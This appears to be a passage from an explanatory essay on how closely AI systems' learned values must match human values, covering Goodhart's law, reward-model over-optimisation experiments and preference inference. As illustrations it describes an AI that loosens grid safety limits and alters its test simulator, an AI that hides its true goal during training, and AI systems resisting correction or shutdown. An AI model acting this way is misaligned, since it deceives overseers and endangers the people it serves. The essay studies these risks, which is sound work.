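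One of their examples is an AI that manages the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its software still passes the tests, creating a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid this trick after discovering it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

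All of this is consistent with the 2*e* limit, because a proxy that was close to the true values everywhere would still be safe. Marklund and colleagues calculate what it would take to specify such a safe proxy. The requirement is so high partly because they consider cases where the vast majority of outcomes have almost no value and a capable system with an arbitrary goal nearly always produces one of them. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that a future without inherited human values would contain almost nothing of worth, so anyone who rejects that claim can reject these conditions too. Even if the requirement holds, developers may be able to meet it. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and what they think is wrong.

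*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some gap between a system's proxy and its intended goal is inevitable, because developers can't specify exactly what they intend and training never produces a model that fully satisfies even the objective they do specify. The paper warns that this puts general-purpose AI at risk of the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation makes the true result worse. But people who think a close approximation is enough already accept that there will be a gap, so refuting them would require showing that the gap is large for some options the system is likely to consider.

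### Whether language models are already close enough

Some people think language models have already largely solved the problem of describing human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) based this view on OpenAI's GPT-4, which gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even when their words allowed another reading. He concluded that AI was on course to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person.

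Barnett argues that researchers at MIRI expected this to be difficult. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a genie is told to get someone's mother out of a building and throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. Barnett doesn't expect AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like these. He also thinks human-level judgement is the right standard, since Yudkowsky's essay was about capturing the judgements "you would make", not those of an ideal moral authority.

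He argues that people can ask a language model whether an outcome is good and read the answer, which gives them a usable description of human values to build into another system. This claim is narrower than some critics thought. He doesn't say that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI's researchers thought AI would never understand those values.

In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replies that he never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argues that the hard part is getting the right values into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes them a small target that training is unlikely to hit by chance.

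A defender of Barnett's position can answer that language models make human values easier to specify, because a developer can write a short instruction to ask the model instead of describing those values in full. A critic objects that an instruction to telephone a random person and ask what is good would be just as short, and that nobody thinks it would solve the problem. Others find the comparison unfair because a person on the telephone would be slow and would know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share its knowledge.

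Another dispute is about why an AI's beliefs should be easier to get right than its preferences. One critic says that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but an AI with bad preferences can still predict the world well. An opponent replies that developers can provide similar feedback in training by penalising bad behaviour in as many examples as they like.

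The critic responds with the example of an AI that developers are training to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose its actual goal is to calculate digits of pi, but it believes that making diamonds is the best way to do this, perhaps because it knows what its programmers want. It would behave just as they hoped in training, so the penalties would never correct its goal.

It is hard to tell from an AI's good behaviour whether it cares about human morality or only predicts it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 could conceivably predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises in the way one might naturally expect of a person. He also says that the ease of aligning GPT-4 doesn't immediately imply that an AI smarter than people will be easy to align.

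Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, thinks the argument about caring misses the main problem, which is whether a powerful AI would still care about people's preferences in new situations and under much greater optimisation pressure. He believes current language models do care about them. He would be more optimistic if developers could build language models that resisted jailbreaks without extra filters on their inputs or outputs.

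His doubt, like the example of the million plans, concerns the gap between average and pointwise error. Sensible answers to the questions people normally ask are evidence of low average error on those questions. Jailbreaks show that someone who searches for bad answers can find them, and an AI that optimised against a language model's judgements would in effect be searching for them as well.

Agreement in conversation may also not carry over to other settings. A robot has to recognise people to avoid hurting them, and keep recognising them if technology changes what people are like. It can also act in far more ways than a chatbot, which gives it more chances to exploit any difference between its values and theirs. Learned values that are safe in a chatbot could therefore be dangerous in a robot. Optimists reply that words capture most of what matters about human values, so a system that handles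 those values well in text should need little more to do so elsewhere.

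## How hard the system optimises and whether errors can be corrected

Learned values usually need to be more accurate when a system searches harder for options that score well. The 2*e* limit on regret holds only if *e* is the largest error among the options the system can reach, and a wider search usually reaches options where the model's error is larger.

### Regressional and extremal failures

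*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. Two of them, the regressional and extremal forms, can arise just from searching for high proxy scores.

In the *regressional* form, the option with the highest score probably owes part of that score to luck. Suppose the true values of plans follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of plans are worth between 40 and 60. The learned score of each plan is its true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case. The expected true value of a plan is

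average + (score − average) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. With V at 100 and E at 25, the fraction is 0.8, so a plan that scores 80 is worth 74 on average.

The more plans the system searches, the more the top score overstates that plan's value. The top-scoring plan out of ten scores about 67 and is worth about 64, while the top-scoring plan out of 10,000 scores about 93 and is worth about 84. The second plan is still much better, so searching harder was worthwhile. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this form is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but by itself it only makes the results worse than expected.

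The *extremal* form can make them worse. It occurs when a search leaves the region where the proxy was accurate. Suppose the true value of an answer *L* hundred words long is 10*L* − *L*², which peaks at 500 words. A developer has data only on answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, and fits a straight line to that data.

| Length of answer | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 9 | 9.3 |
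| 200 words | 16 | 15.3 |
| 300 words | 21 | 21.3 |
| 500 words | 25 | 33.3 |
| 1,000 words | 0 | 63.3 |

The line is within 0.7 points of the truth at every length in the data. A system that can write at most 300 words will do well by following it, but a system that can write 1,000 words will write that many and produce something worthless. The two systems have the same learned values and differ only in the range they can search. Gao and colleagues mention a real case of this problem, in which optimised language models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

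The other two forms involve a change in the world. In the *causal* form, acting on a measure changes what made it useful. For example, a company that picks a site for its strong winds may build so many windmills there that the wind slows down. In the *adversarial* form, someone with different goals exploits the measure, as snake farmers did when the British paid for dead snakes.

### The over-optimisation experiment of 2022

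To find out how much optimisation a reward model can withstand, a researcher has to know the true values, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

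They optimised in two ways, by picking the best of *n* answers and by reinforcement learning. For both, they used a standard measure, the KL divergence, of how far the resulting behaviour had moved from the starting model's. For the best of *n* answers, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is 0 for a single answer, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

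The proxy score kept rising as optimisation continued, but the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- for the best of *n*, *d*(α − β*d*)
- for reinforcement learning, *d*(α − β ln *d*)

α determines the early gains and β determines how quickly they fade. On the first curve, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 point when *d* is 2, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 answers, and returns to zero when *d* is 4. If a better reward model halves β, the peak moves to a *d* of 4 and the gain there doubles to 2 points.

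Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They suggest that α partly reflects regressional error, since this error reduces gains without reversing them, and that β mostly reflects extremal error.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as much data improved it substantially.

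A language model with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. But the gold scores of both models peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points.

The experiment's main weakness is that its "true values" came from a model much like the proxies. Gao and colleagues point out that people's labels can also differ from what they really want, a source of error their setup leaves out. They also don't expect their curves to hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

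### What later experiments add

The rise and fall has since appeared in other settings. *RePO* (2025) fitted one of Gao and colleagues' curves to a training method that has no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a result by Khalaf and colleagues that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that choose among a model's answers. That result can't apply to a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, because Razin and colleagues proved that such a model never causes a decline.

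Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tackle the part that Gao and colleagues left unclear, which is how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. They assume that true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain from optimisation cannot exceed

σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*))

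where *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. When *K* is the smaller term, more optimisation can help. When the other term is smaller, the data are the constraint, and further optimisation can't raise the limit.

Because of the logarithm, each additional comparison helps less than the last. Even if every answer suited every request, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The formula also suggests that a developer with ten times as many comparisons can choose from about ten times as many answers before the data become the constraint, since *K* is roughly ln *n* − 1 for the best of *n* answers.

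Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of *M* explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, and the logarithm alone explained 99.0 per cent, so the test hardly distinguishes the two. A gain proportional to the number of comparisons explained only 57.1 per cent, which rules it out. The researchers have not tested the formula with human preferences or by training a language model.

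A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is also a poor guide to how much optimisation it can withstand. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used these judges to train other models to write. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. On stories by human writers, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger "gold" judge, which served as the standard. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge preferred the stories from models trained with verdict-only judges.

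In one case, training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0 to 83.2 per cent. The writing model trained with this judge reached a rating of 803 on a scale like the one used for chess players, then fell to 501. By that point, a writing model trained with the original, less accurate judge was rated 542. The more accurate judge was therefore the better choice if the developer stopped training at the peak, but not if training continued.

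The two kinds of judge also had different training, so these results don't show that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit. The gold judge also gave only verdicts, which may have favoured the verdict-only judges, and a smaller follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Among the verdict-only judges, larger ones trained better writing models, even when the judge was already bigger than the writing model.

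### Rare, large errors

Whether a search ends in mild disappointment or collapse depends mainly on how common very large errors are. In the earlier example of plans worth 50 on average, suppose the model now scores 999 plans in 1,000 exactly right but overrates the remaining one by 100 to 1,000 points. The average size of its errors is about 0.55 points, compared with about 4 points for the bell-curve errors.

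| Plans searched | Value of the best plan | Value of the chosen plan, bell-curve errors | Value of the chosen plan, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 64 | 65 |
| 100 | 75 | 72 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 79 | 62 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 84 | 51 |

The model with rare errors does slightly better in small searches, which usually don't include a badly overrated plan. A search of 10,000 plans almost always includes several, and one of them gets the top score because of the model's error. The chosen plan is worth little more than one picked at random.

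*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the proxy as the true value plus an independent error. The effect of selecting the options with the highest proxy scores depends on the *tail* of each distribution, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. If the errors follow a bell curve, which has a light tail, the proxy loses its usefulness only very slowly. If the errors have a heavier tail, the true value may stop improving. If their tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true values, further selection lowers the true value. If the true values have the heavier tail, selection keeps working, because an extreme score is more likely to come from an exceptionally good option than from an exceptionally large error.

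Even a high correlation between the proxy and the true value may not make strong selection safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors: selection can become counterproductive when it keeps a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.99, this threshold is 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

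The rule does not always hold. In another of their cases, both the true values and the errors had heavy tails, and selection became harmful only when it kept about one option in four million. They also show that in the worst case, where the largest errors favour the worst options, selection can make the expected result infinitely bad, even if the error averages zero at every level of true value.

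El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The designer's measure of satisfaction underestimates this drift but has a correlation of 0.8 with the true measure. Out of 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the best had a true score of 56,539, while the version that scored highest on the designer's measure had a true score of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show how large errors can arise when a system changes the people it serves.

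Heavy tails also weaken the usual safeguard of penalising a language model for moving away from its starting point. Suppose the starting model gives a worthless answer once in a billion times, and the reward model overrates that answer by 10,000 points. If training makes the model give this answer 1 per cent of the time, its average score rises by about 100 points. The KL divergence, which determines the penalty, is only about 0.15, less than the 0.19 that comes from picking the better of two answers. The penalty is therefore small, even though the true reward has not improved.

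If the reward model's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, it would overrate an answer that rare by only about 30 points. A model that gave the answer 1 per cent of the time would add 0.3 points to its average score, so it would gain more by writing better answers.

### Why training misses even the stated objective

We have assumed so far that the system always finds the option with the highest learned value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives three reasons why training falls short even of the objective that developers write down. A network of limited size can't represent the ideal solution exactly (*approximation error*). The training data are a finite and often biased sample of the situations the system will meet (*estimation error*). And training stops before it finds the best solution the network could represent (*optimisation error*). Deployment can add to the problem,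 because a system that changes its surroundings also changes the situations it has to handle.

The paper concludes from this, and from results like El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. The true goal can't be written down, so nobody can measure the tail of the errors or work out in advance when optimisation will start to do harm. Developers could stop training early to leave a safety margin, or restrict the size of the model.

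The argument shows that some error exists, but not that the errors have a heavy tail. The paper acknowledges that the mathematical results hold only for particular families of distributions, and calls the harmful case a "plausible default". If nobody can know the tail of the errors, nobody can be sure that it is heavy. The same uncertainty makes the proposed limit hard to apply, since a developer who can't tell how much optimisation is too much doesn't know how large a margin to leave. Optimisation error also differs from the other two kinds of error, because a developer who stops early increases it on purpose.

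### Ways to need less precision

A developer can make the system rely less on its learned values instead of making them more accurate. A *quantilizer* does this by ranking the options that people might ordinarily choose and picking one at random from the top fraction, such as the best 1 per cent.

Picking at random from the 1 per cent of ordinary options that the model scores highest limits the expected harm, even if nobody knows where the model's errors are. A system that does this is at most 100 times as likely to choose any given option as someone who picks at random from all the ordinary options, so its expected harm is at most 100 times theirs. If one ordinary plan in a million would cause a disaster, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000, even if the model gives the disastrous plan the highest score.

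In the example with rare large errors, the overrated plans are all in the top 1 per cent and make up a tenth of it, so the quantilizer picks one 10 per cent of the time. Its choice is worth about 74 on average with either rare large errors or bell-curve errors. Compared with the best-scoring of 10,000 plans, that is 10 points less when errors follow a bell curve and 23 points more when they are rare but large.

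A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary options are. If one in 1,000 of them were disastrous, a quantilizer that made those options up to 100 times more likely could have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The risk also adds up over many decisions. A quantilizer can't be relied on for a task that needs a plan far better than anything people would normally think of.

A system can also search for the highest score but stop before reaching it. Aouad and colleagues mention a geometric account by Karwowski and colleagues of why this can work for systems that act over many steps. The possible policies form a shape with flat faces. Training moves through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy until it reaches a face, then must slide along that face, which may lower the true value. If a developer knows that the direction of the true values is within 30 degrees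 of the proxy's, then any movement less than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction must raise the true value. She can let training continue until it turns that far. She needs a reliable upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true values, and a cautious limit will often stop training too soon.

Neth's version of early stopping requires less, since people need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. In the example of happiness and beauty, someone who noticed true value starting to fall could have stopped the system near the peak without knowing how much either feature was worth. Ordering agreement would be enough, but a person would have to judge the order correctly and in time. This is harder when the damage appears slowly or can't be undone.

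In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not increase the gold score at any given distance from that model.

Another approach is to treat the values as uncertain and average over several possibilities. Suppose the developer in the answer-length example gives equal weight to the straight line and the true curve. Their average peaks at 800 words, where the answer is worth 16. This is worse than the 25 she could have got at 500 words, but much better than the zero she gets at 1,000 words by trusting the line alone.

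Averaging the candidates works only if one of them is close to the truth and has enough weight. If the developer gives the curve a weight of 10 per cent, the average keeps rising past 1,000 words, and the system again writes a worthless answer. If every candidate is a rising line, averaging them can't reveal that long answers are bad. A system that optimises the average will look for options that all the candidates overrate.

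Reward models provide some evidence of this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that averaging the scores of several reward models was not significantly better than using the newest one alone. Averaging and taking the lowest score both worked substantially better with larger reward models.

### Correcting errors over time

Developers don't have to get the values right at the first attempt if they can find errors and retrain the system. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If developers divide the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by β*d* ln *k*. Going from one round to four therefore helps as much as going from four to 16. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It also implies that repetition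 doesn't reduce regressional error.

Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds, using a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. In each round they collected its preferences between the latest language model's answers, so the new reward model learned about the kind of answer that had exploited the old one. After one round, heavy optimisation drove the gold score below zero. After four rounds, the methods they tested for combining data kept the score positive at the same distance from the starting model, as long as each round restarted from the original language model. Keeping all the data from previous rounds worked best. The gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

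Starting again mattered because over-optimised models were hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A developer can go back to a saved copy of a language model, but she can't do the same with a power grid or a society that an AI has already changed.

Corrections can also create new errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. An older model favoured long answers, a well-known fault. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this fault, favoured short answers instead and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The researchers reduced both faults by removing the part of each model's internal activity that tracked length. This technique worked less well against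 a tendency to reward flattery and agreement with the user.

More feedback also can't correct an error that the feedback itself contains, such as the theme-park visitor's faulty memory of the queues.

How much initial error is tolerable then depends partly on speed. Katja Grace compares how quickly people can correct an AI's values with how quickly the AI gains influence. As a rough illustration, suppose the possible damage is proportional to the error multiplied by the AI's influence, and that its influence doubles every year. If people remove half of the remaining error each year, the possible damage stays the same. If they remove 60 per cent, it falls by almost nine-tenths in ten years. If they remove only 30 per cent, it grows about 29-fold over the same period, even though the AI's values get closer to people's every year.

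An AI with roughly correct values might speed up the correction of its remaining errors. If it wanted to do what people value and knew that its model of their values was imperfect, it would have a reason to ask questions, point out doubtful cases and accept changes. Its initial values would then only have to be good enough to start this process.

But the AI would judge each proposed improvement by the values and methods it already had. The mind without boredom would see no fault in endless repetition. An AI confident in a slightly wrong model might treat people's corrections as mistakes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that optimisation tends to favour systems that resist correction, because being modified or shut down would stop them from scoring well. If that is right, an AI would need to start with at least one correct value, a willingness to let people correct the others.

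## Whether human judgements are definite enough to match in degree

A model of someone's values can't usefully be more exact than the values themselves. So the precision worth aiming for depends on what people can tell a developer, how many questions they must answer to convey it, and whether they have exact values to report.

### What each standard costs in answers

Suppose a developer wants one person's values for 100 outcomes. Verdict agreement takes 100 answers, one for each outcome. A full ranking has about 9 × 10^157 possible orders, and a comparison rules out half of the remaining ones at best, so even a person who never makes a mistake needs at least 525 comparisons. A simple method comes close to this minimum. The developer adds outcomes to a list one at a time, comparing each new one with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half it belongs in, and so on. This never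 takes more than 573 comparisons.

A match in degree would take little more work if people could answer exact questions about gambles. Suppose a person has picked the best of 100 outcomes, A, and the worst, C, which score 100 and 0. The developer asks whether she would rather have another outcome, B, or an even chance of A or C, then changes the odds so that each answer halves the range in which B's score can lie. Six answers place B's score to within 0.8 points, so scoring all 98 outcomes other than A and C takes 588 answers.

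But if B is worth 80, in the sixth question she has to choose between B and a 79.7 per cent chance of A. Few people would have a firm answer, and many would answer differently on another day. The developer then has to estimate how often she picks each option. If her choices split almost evenly, estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, takes about 385 repeats of the question. Estimating it to within 1 point takes about 9,600, because five times the precision requires 25 times as many answers.

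Lopsided choices need fewer repeats to measure, but small errors in the measured rate matter more. About 750 answers can establish, to within a percentage point, that a person picks one option 98 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rate of 97 per cent implies a gap of 3.5 between the two options' scores, while 99 per cent implies a gap of 4.6.

Measuring the 99 gaps between neighbours in the ranking, at 385 repeats each, would take about 38,000 answers. Nobody will answer the same question 385 times, so developers ask many people instead. The rate then reflects disagreement between people as well as each person's uncertainty. Reward models need fewer answers because they pool similar comparisons, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that choices reveal differences in reward only for the kinds of options that the comparisons cover.

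### Why choices leave values open

More answers don't help if several sets of values explain them equally well. A man who buys cigarettes every day could value smoking and choose well, or value his health and give in to temptation. His purchases would even fit with him disliking smoking more than anything else and reliably picking whatever he likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem applies to all behaviour. They describe a person by a set of values and a *planner*, which turns values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any values, some planner produces that behaviour from those values. Watching the person in more situations doesn't necessarily help, because some planner will fit the new behaviour too.

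Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner, and find that it favours the wrong answers. One very simple account is that the person wants to do exactly what he does and never makes a mistake. Another gives him no preferences at all. A programmer can also take any sensible account and put a minus sign in front of both the values and the planner, which hardly lengthens the program. The result is an absurd account in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

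Without further assumptions, whatever an AI does, its regret would be at least half the largest possible under some values that fit the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers have to supply *normative assumptions*, which observation cannot provide. They think people already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

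This result is no help to those who think a ranking is enough. Values with the sign reversed get every verdict and every ranking wrong, so the problem affects all four standards. But a weak assumption, such as that people usually pick what they prefer when the choice is easy, rules out the reversed values and recovers much of the order. It doesn't recover degree. Suppose a person picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, and her choices depend on the gap in value divided by the amount of noise in her judgement:

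- If the noise is 1, the gap between A and B is 1.
- If the noise is 2, the gap between A and B is 2.

Doubling the noise in every comparison would only change the unit, but it matters if some comparisons are noisier than others. If she also picks B over C 73 per cent of the time and both comparisons are equally noisy, B is halfway between C and A. If comparing B with C is twice as noisy as comparing A with B, B is two-thirds of the way from C to A.

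Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, attributes uneven noise to limited attention. Two answers can split raters evenly because they are almost equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few raters notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in quality. Xing proves that choices reveal only the gap multiplied by the attention raters gave it, so no number of ordinary comparisons can separate the gap from the attention.

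Uneven attention can also make the ranking wrong. In a version of Xing's example, A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters pick A over either B or C 60 per cent of the time, but they pick B over C 88 per cent of the time because C's faults are obvious beside B. Although the majority is right about every pair, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first, because B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons and A wins only 60 per cent.

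Inattention also increases the number of choices needed to learn the order. If 55 per cent of raters choose the better of two answers, any method needs at least 81 choices to identify it with at most a 5 per cent chance of error, according to Xing's formula. If attention halves, so that only about 52.5 per cent choose it, the minimum rises to about 324.

Xing reanalysed an experiment to see what a single choice reveals. In it, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. This supports the use of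 response times in *ResponseRank*, although judging angles is simpler than judging what matters.

Beliefs complicate the inference too. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home may not mind getting wet, or may expect a dry day. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience together. An analyst who can safely assume one of these has a better chance of inferring the others. For example, if a player who is serving wants only to win the game, the player's choices are evidence of what he or she expects to happen. The paper also reports that some predictions about behaviour in new circumstances hold under every explanation that fits, so a developer may not need to choose between the explanations.

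### How errors in the model of the person carry over

Every method therefore assumes something about how people turn values into choices, and the assumption will be at least slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan show that, in the worst case, a tiny difference between a person's behaviour and the developer's model of it can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred values.

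Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if someone picks A over B 99.9 per cent of the time, the gap between their scores for A and B is 6.9. The gap is 9.2 at a rate of 99.99 per cent and infinite at 100 per cent. An ordinary dataset couldn't distinguish these rates.

More encouragingly, Hong and colleagues also prove that under a condition called *log-concavity*, the error in the inferred values grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Roughly, this condition requires the data to count more and more heavily against a set of values the further it is from the best fit. The researchers' tests on control tasks, with both simulated and human behaviour, supported the theory.

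Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic about methods that infer rewards from behaviour over many steps. They conclude that a very mild error in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the rewards. One source of error they consider is the discount rate. Suppose someone is indifferent between a small reward now and a larger one 100 steps later. The larger reward must be worth 2.7 times as much as the smaller one if later rewards lose 1 per cent of their value with each step of delay, and 169 times as much if they lose 5 per cent.

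The two papers are compatible, because the hopeful result depends on a condition that not all data meet. A developer has some control over whether the data meet it. If the developer asks people to compare complete outcomes, there is no need to guess how they discount delays, and close comparisons give more information about the size of a gap than near-unanimous ones do.

People may also be learning what they like as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose choices improve until, on average, they are as good as the best policy. In general, such a person's behaviour reveals only the best action in each situation, not how the other actions compare. If we also assume that the person picks better actions more often, according to a fixed formula, the paper proves a limit on the error at every outcome, not just on average. The limit depends on how often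 the person encountered each situation. This assumption is awkward because a person could follow the formula perfectly only if they already knew exactly how good each action was.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, look for a way to do without an exact model of what raters believe. They start from cases where raters reward something that didn't happen. In an early experiment, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and approved. A developer who knew what the raters believed could treat their approval as approval of grasping.

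In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories, and the developer knows how much of each relevant feature she sees in them.

| Story | What Alice sees in it | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule-breaking and a moral lesson | −3 |
| 2 | Non-linear storytelling and a moral lesson | 1 |
| 3 | Scariness and a moral lesson | 0 |
| 4 | Three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons | 4 |

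If her ratings are sums, we can work out from the second and fourth stories that she values non-linear storytelling at 2 and moral lessons at −1. From the other two, we can then work out that she values rule-breaking at −2 and scariness at 1. Four ratings are then enough to determine how much she values every possible story.

The method can fail when raters miss something. In a second example, a reviewer doesn't notice a security flaw in one of the programs she rates. Her ratings then contain no information about how bad flaws are, and a developer could infer that she likes them. Adding one program whose flaw she does notice solves the problem, even if she still misses the first flaw.

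Lang and Forré show that a developer without an exact model can use any model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. If the ratings leave no ambiguity under the covering model, the values it gives are correct. A developer who wasn't sure whether Alice cared about length could add it as a fifth feature, which would require at least one more rating, from a story of a different length. If she doesn't care about length, the ratings will give it a value of zero. As with Neth's incomplete proxies, including a feature that doesn't matter does less damage than leaving out one that does.

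So far this is a theory, and it assumes that people can report exact ratings. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal workings of large AI models, which may already represent most of the concepts people use. If that works, developers could work with a rough idea of how people think, but they would still need definite ratings.

### Whether money measures degree

Whitfill and Slocum tried to get definite ratings by asking what an improvement was worth in money. Economists have long asked similar questions about things that have no market price, a method called *contingent valuation*. Courts and governments have used it to value damage to nature.

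The best-known evidence that human judgements are not definite enough to match in degree comes from Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. They asked separate groups of people what they would pay to save migratory birds from accidental deaths. The number of birds ranged from 2,000 to 200,000 across the groups, but the average answer barely rose. If these answers measured value, each bird would be worth about a hundredth as much when 200,000 were at stake as when 2,000 were. Exxon held the original copyright to the study, which came out three years after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, so it had an interest in low estimates of environmental damage.

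The pattern extends beyond birds. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, reviewed 111 studies of environmental benefits that people value without using them. A study passes a *scope test* if people offer to pay significantly more for a larger benefit. Of the studies from 1987 to 2001, 49 per cent failed, as did 59 per cent of the later ones.

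Passing the test doesn't mean that payments rise by a sensible amount. Burrows and colleagues could calculate the *scope elasticity*, roughly the percentage rise in payment for each 1 per cent rise in the benefit, for 21 studies. It was below 0.1 in nine of them and above 0.5 in only three. Saving 100 times as many birds raises the payment by less than 60 per cent if the elasticity is 0.1, and multiplies it by ten if the elasticity is 0.5. Burrows and colleagues think people pay partly for a "warm glow", the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause.

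Defenders of contingent valuation reply that people may reasonably value the second 100,000 birds less than the first, so payments needn't rise in proportion. They also argue that a small, temporary fall in bird numbers is unusually hard to put a price on. They point out that the review by Burrows and colleagues left out tests that ask the same person about several quantities, which give people a chance to learn what their answers imply. They add that whether a study passes can depend on the statistical method used to estimate payments. The OECD says that findings of this kind have led to better questionnaires, but that the method remains controversial after thousands of studies. The economist Jerry Hausman, a long-standing critic, still calls it "hopeless".

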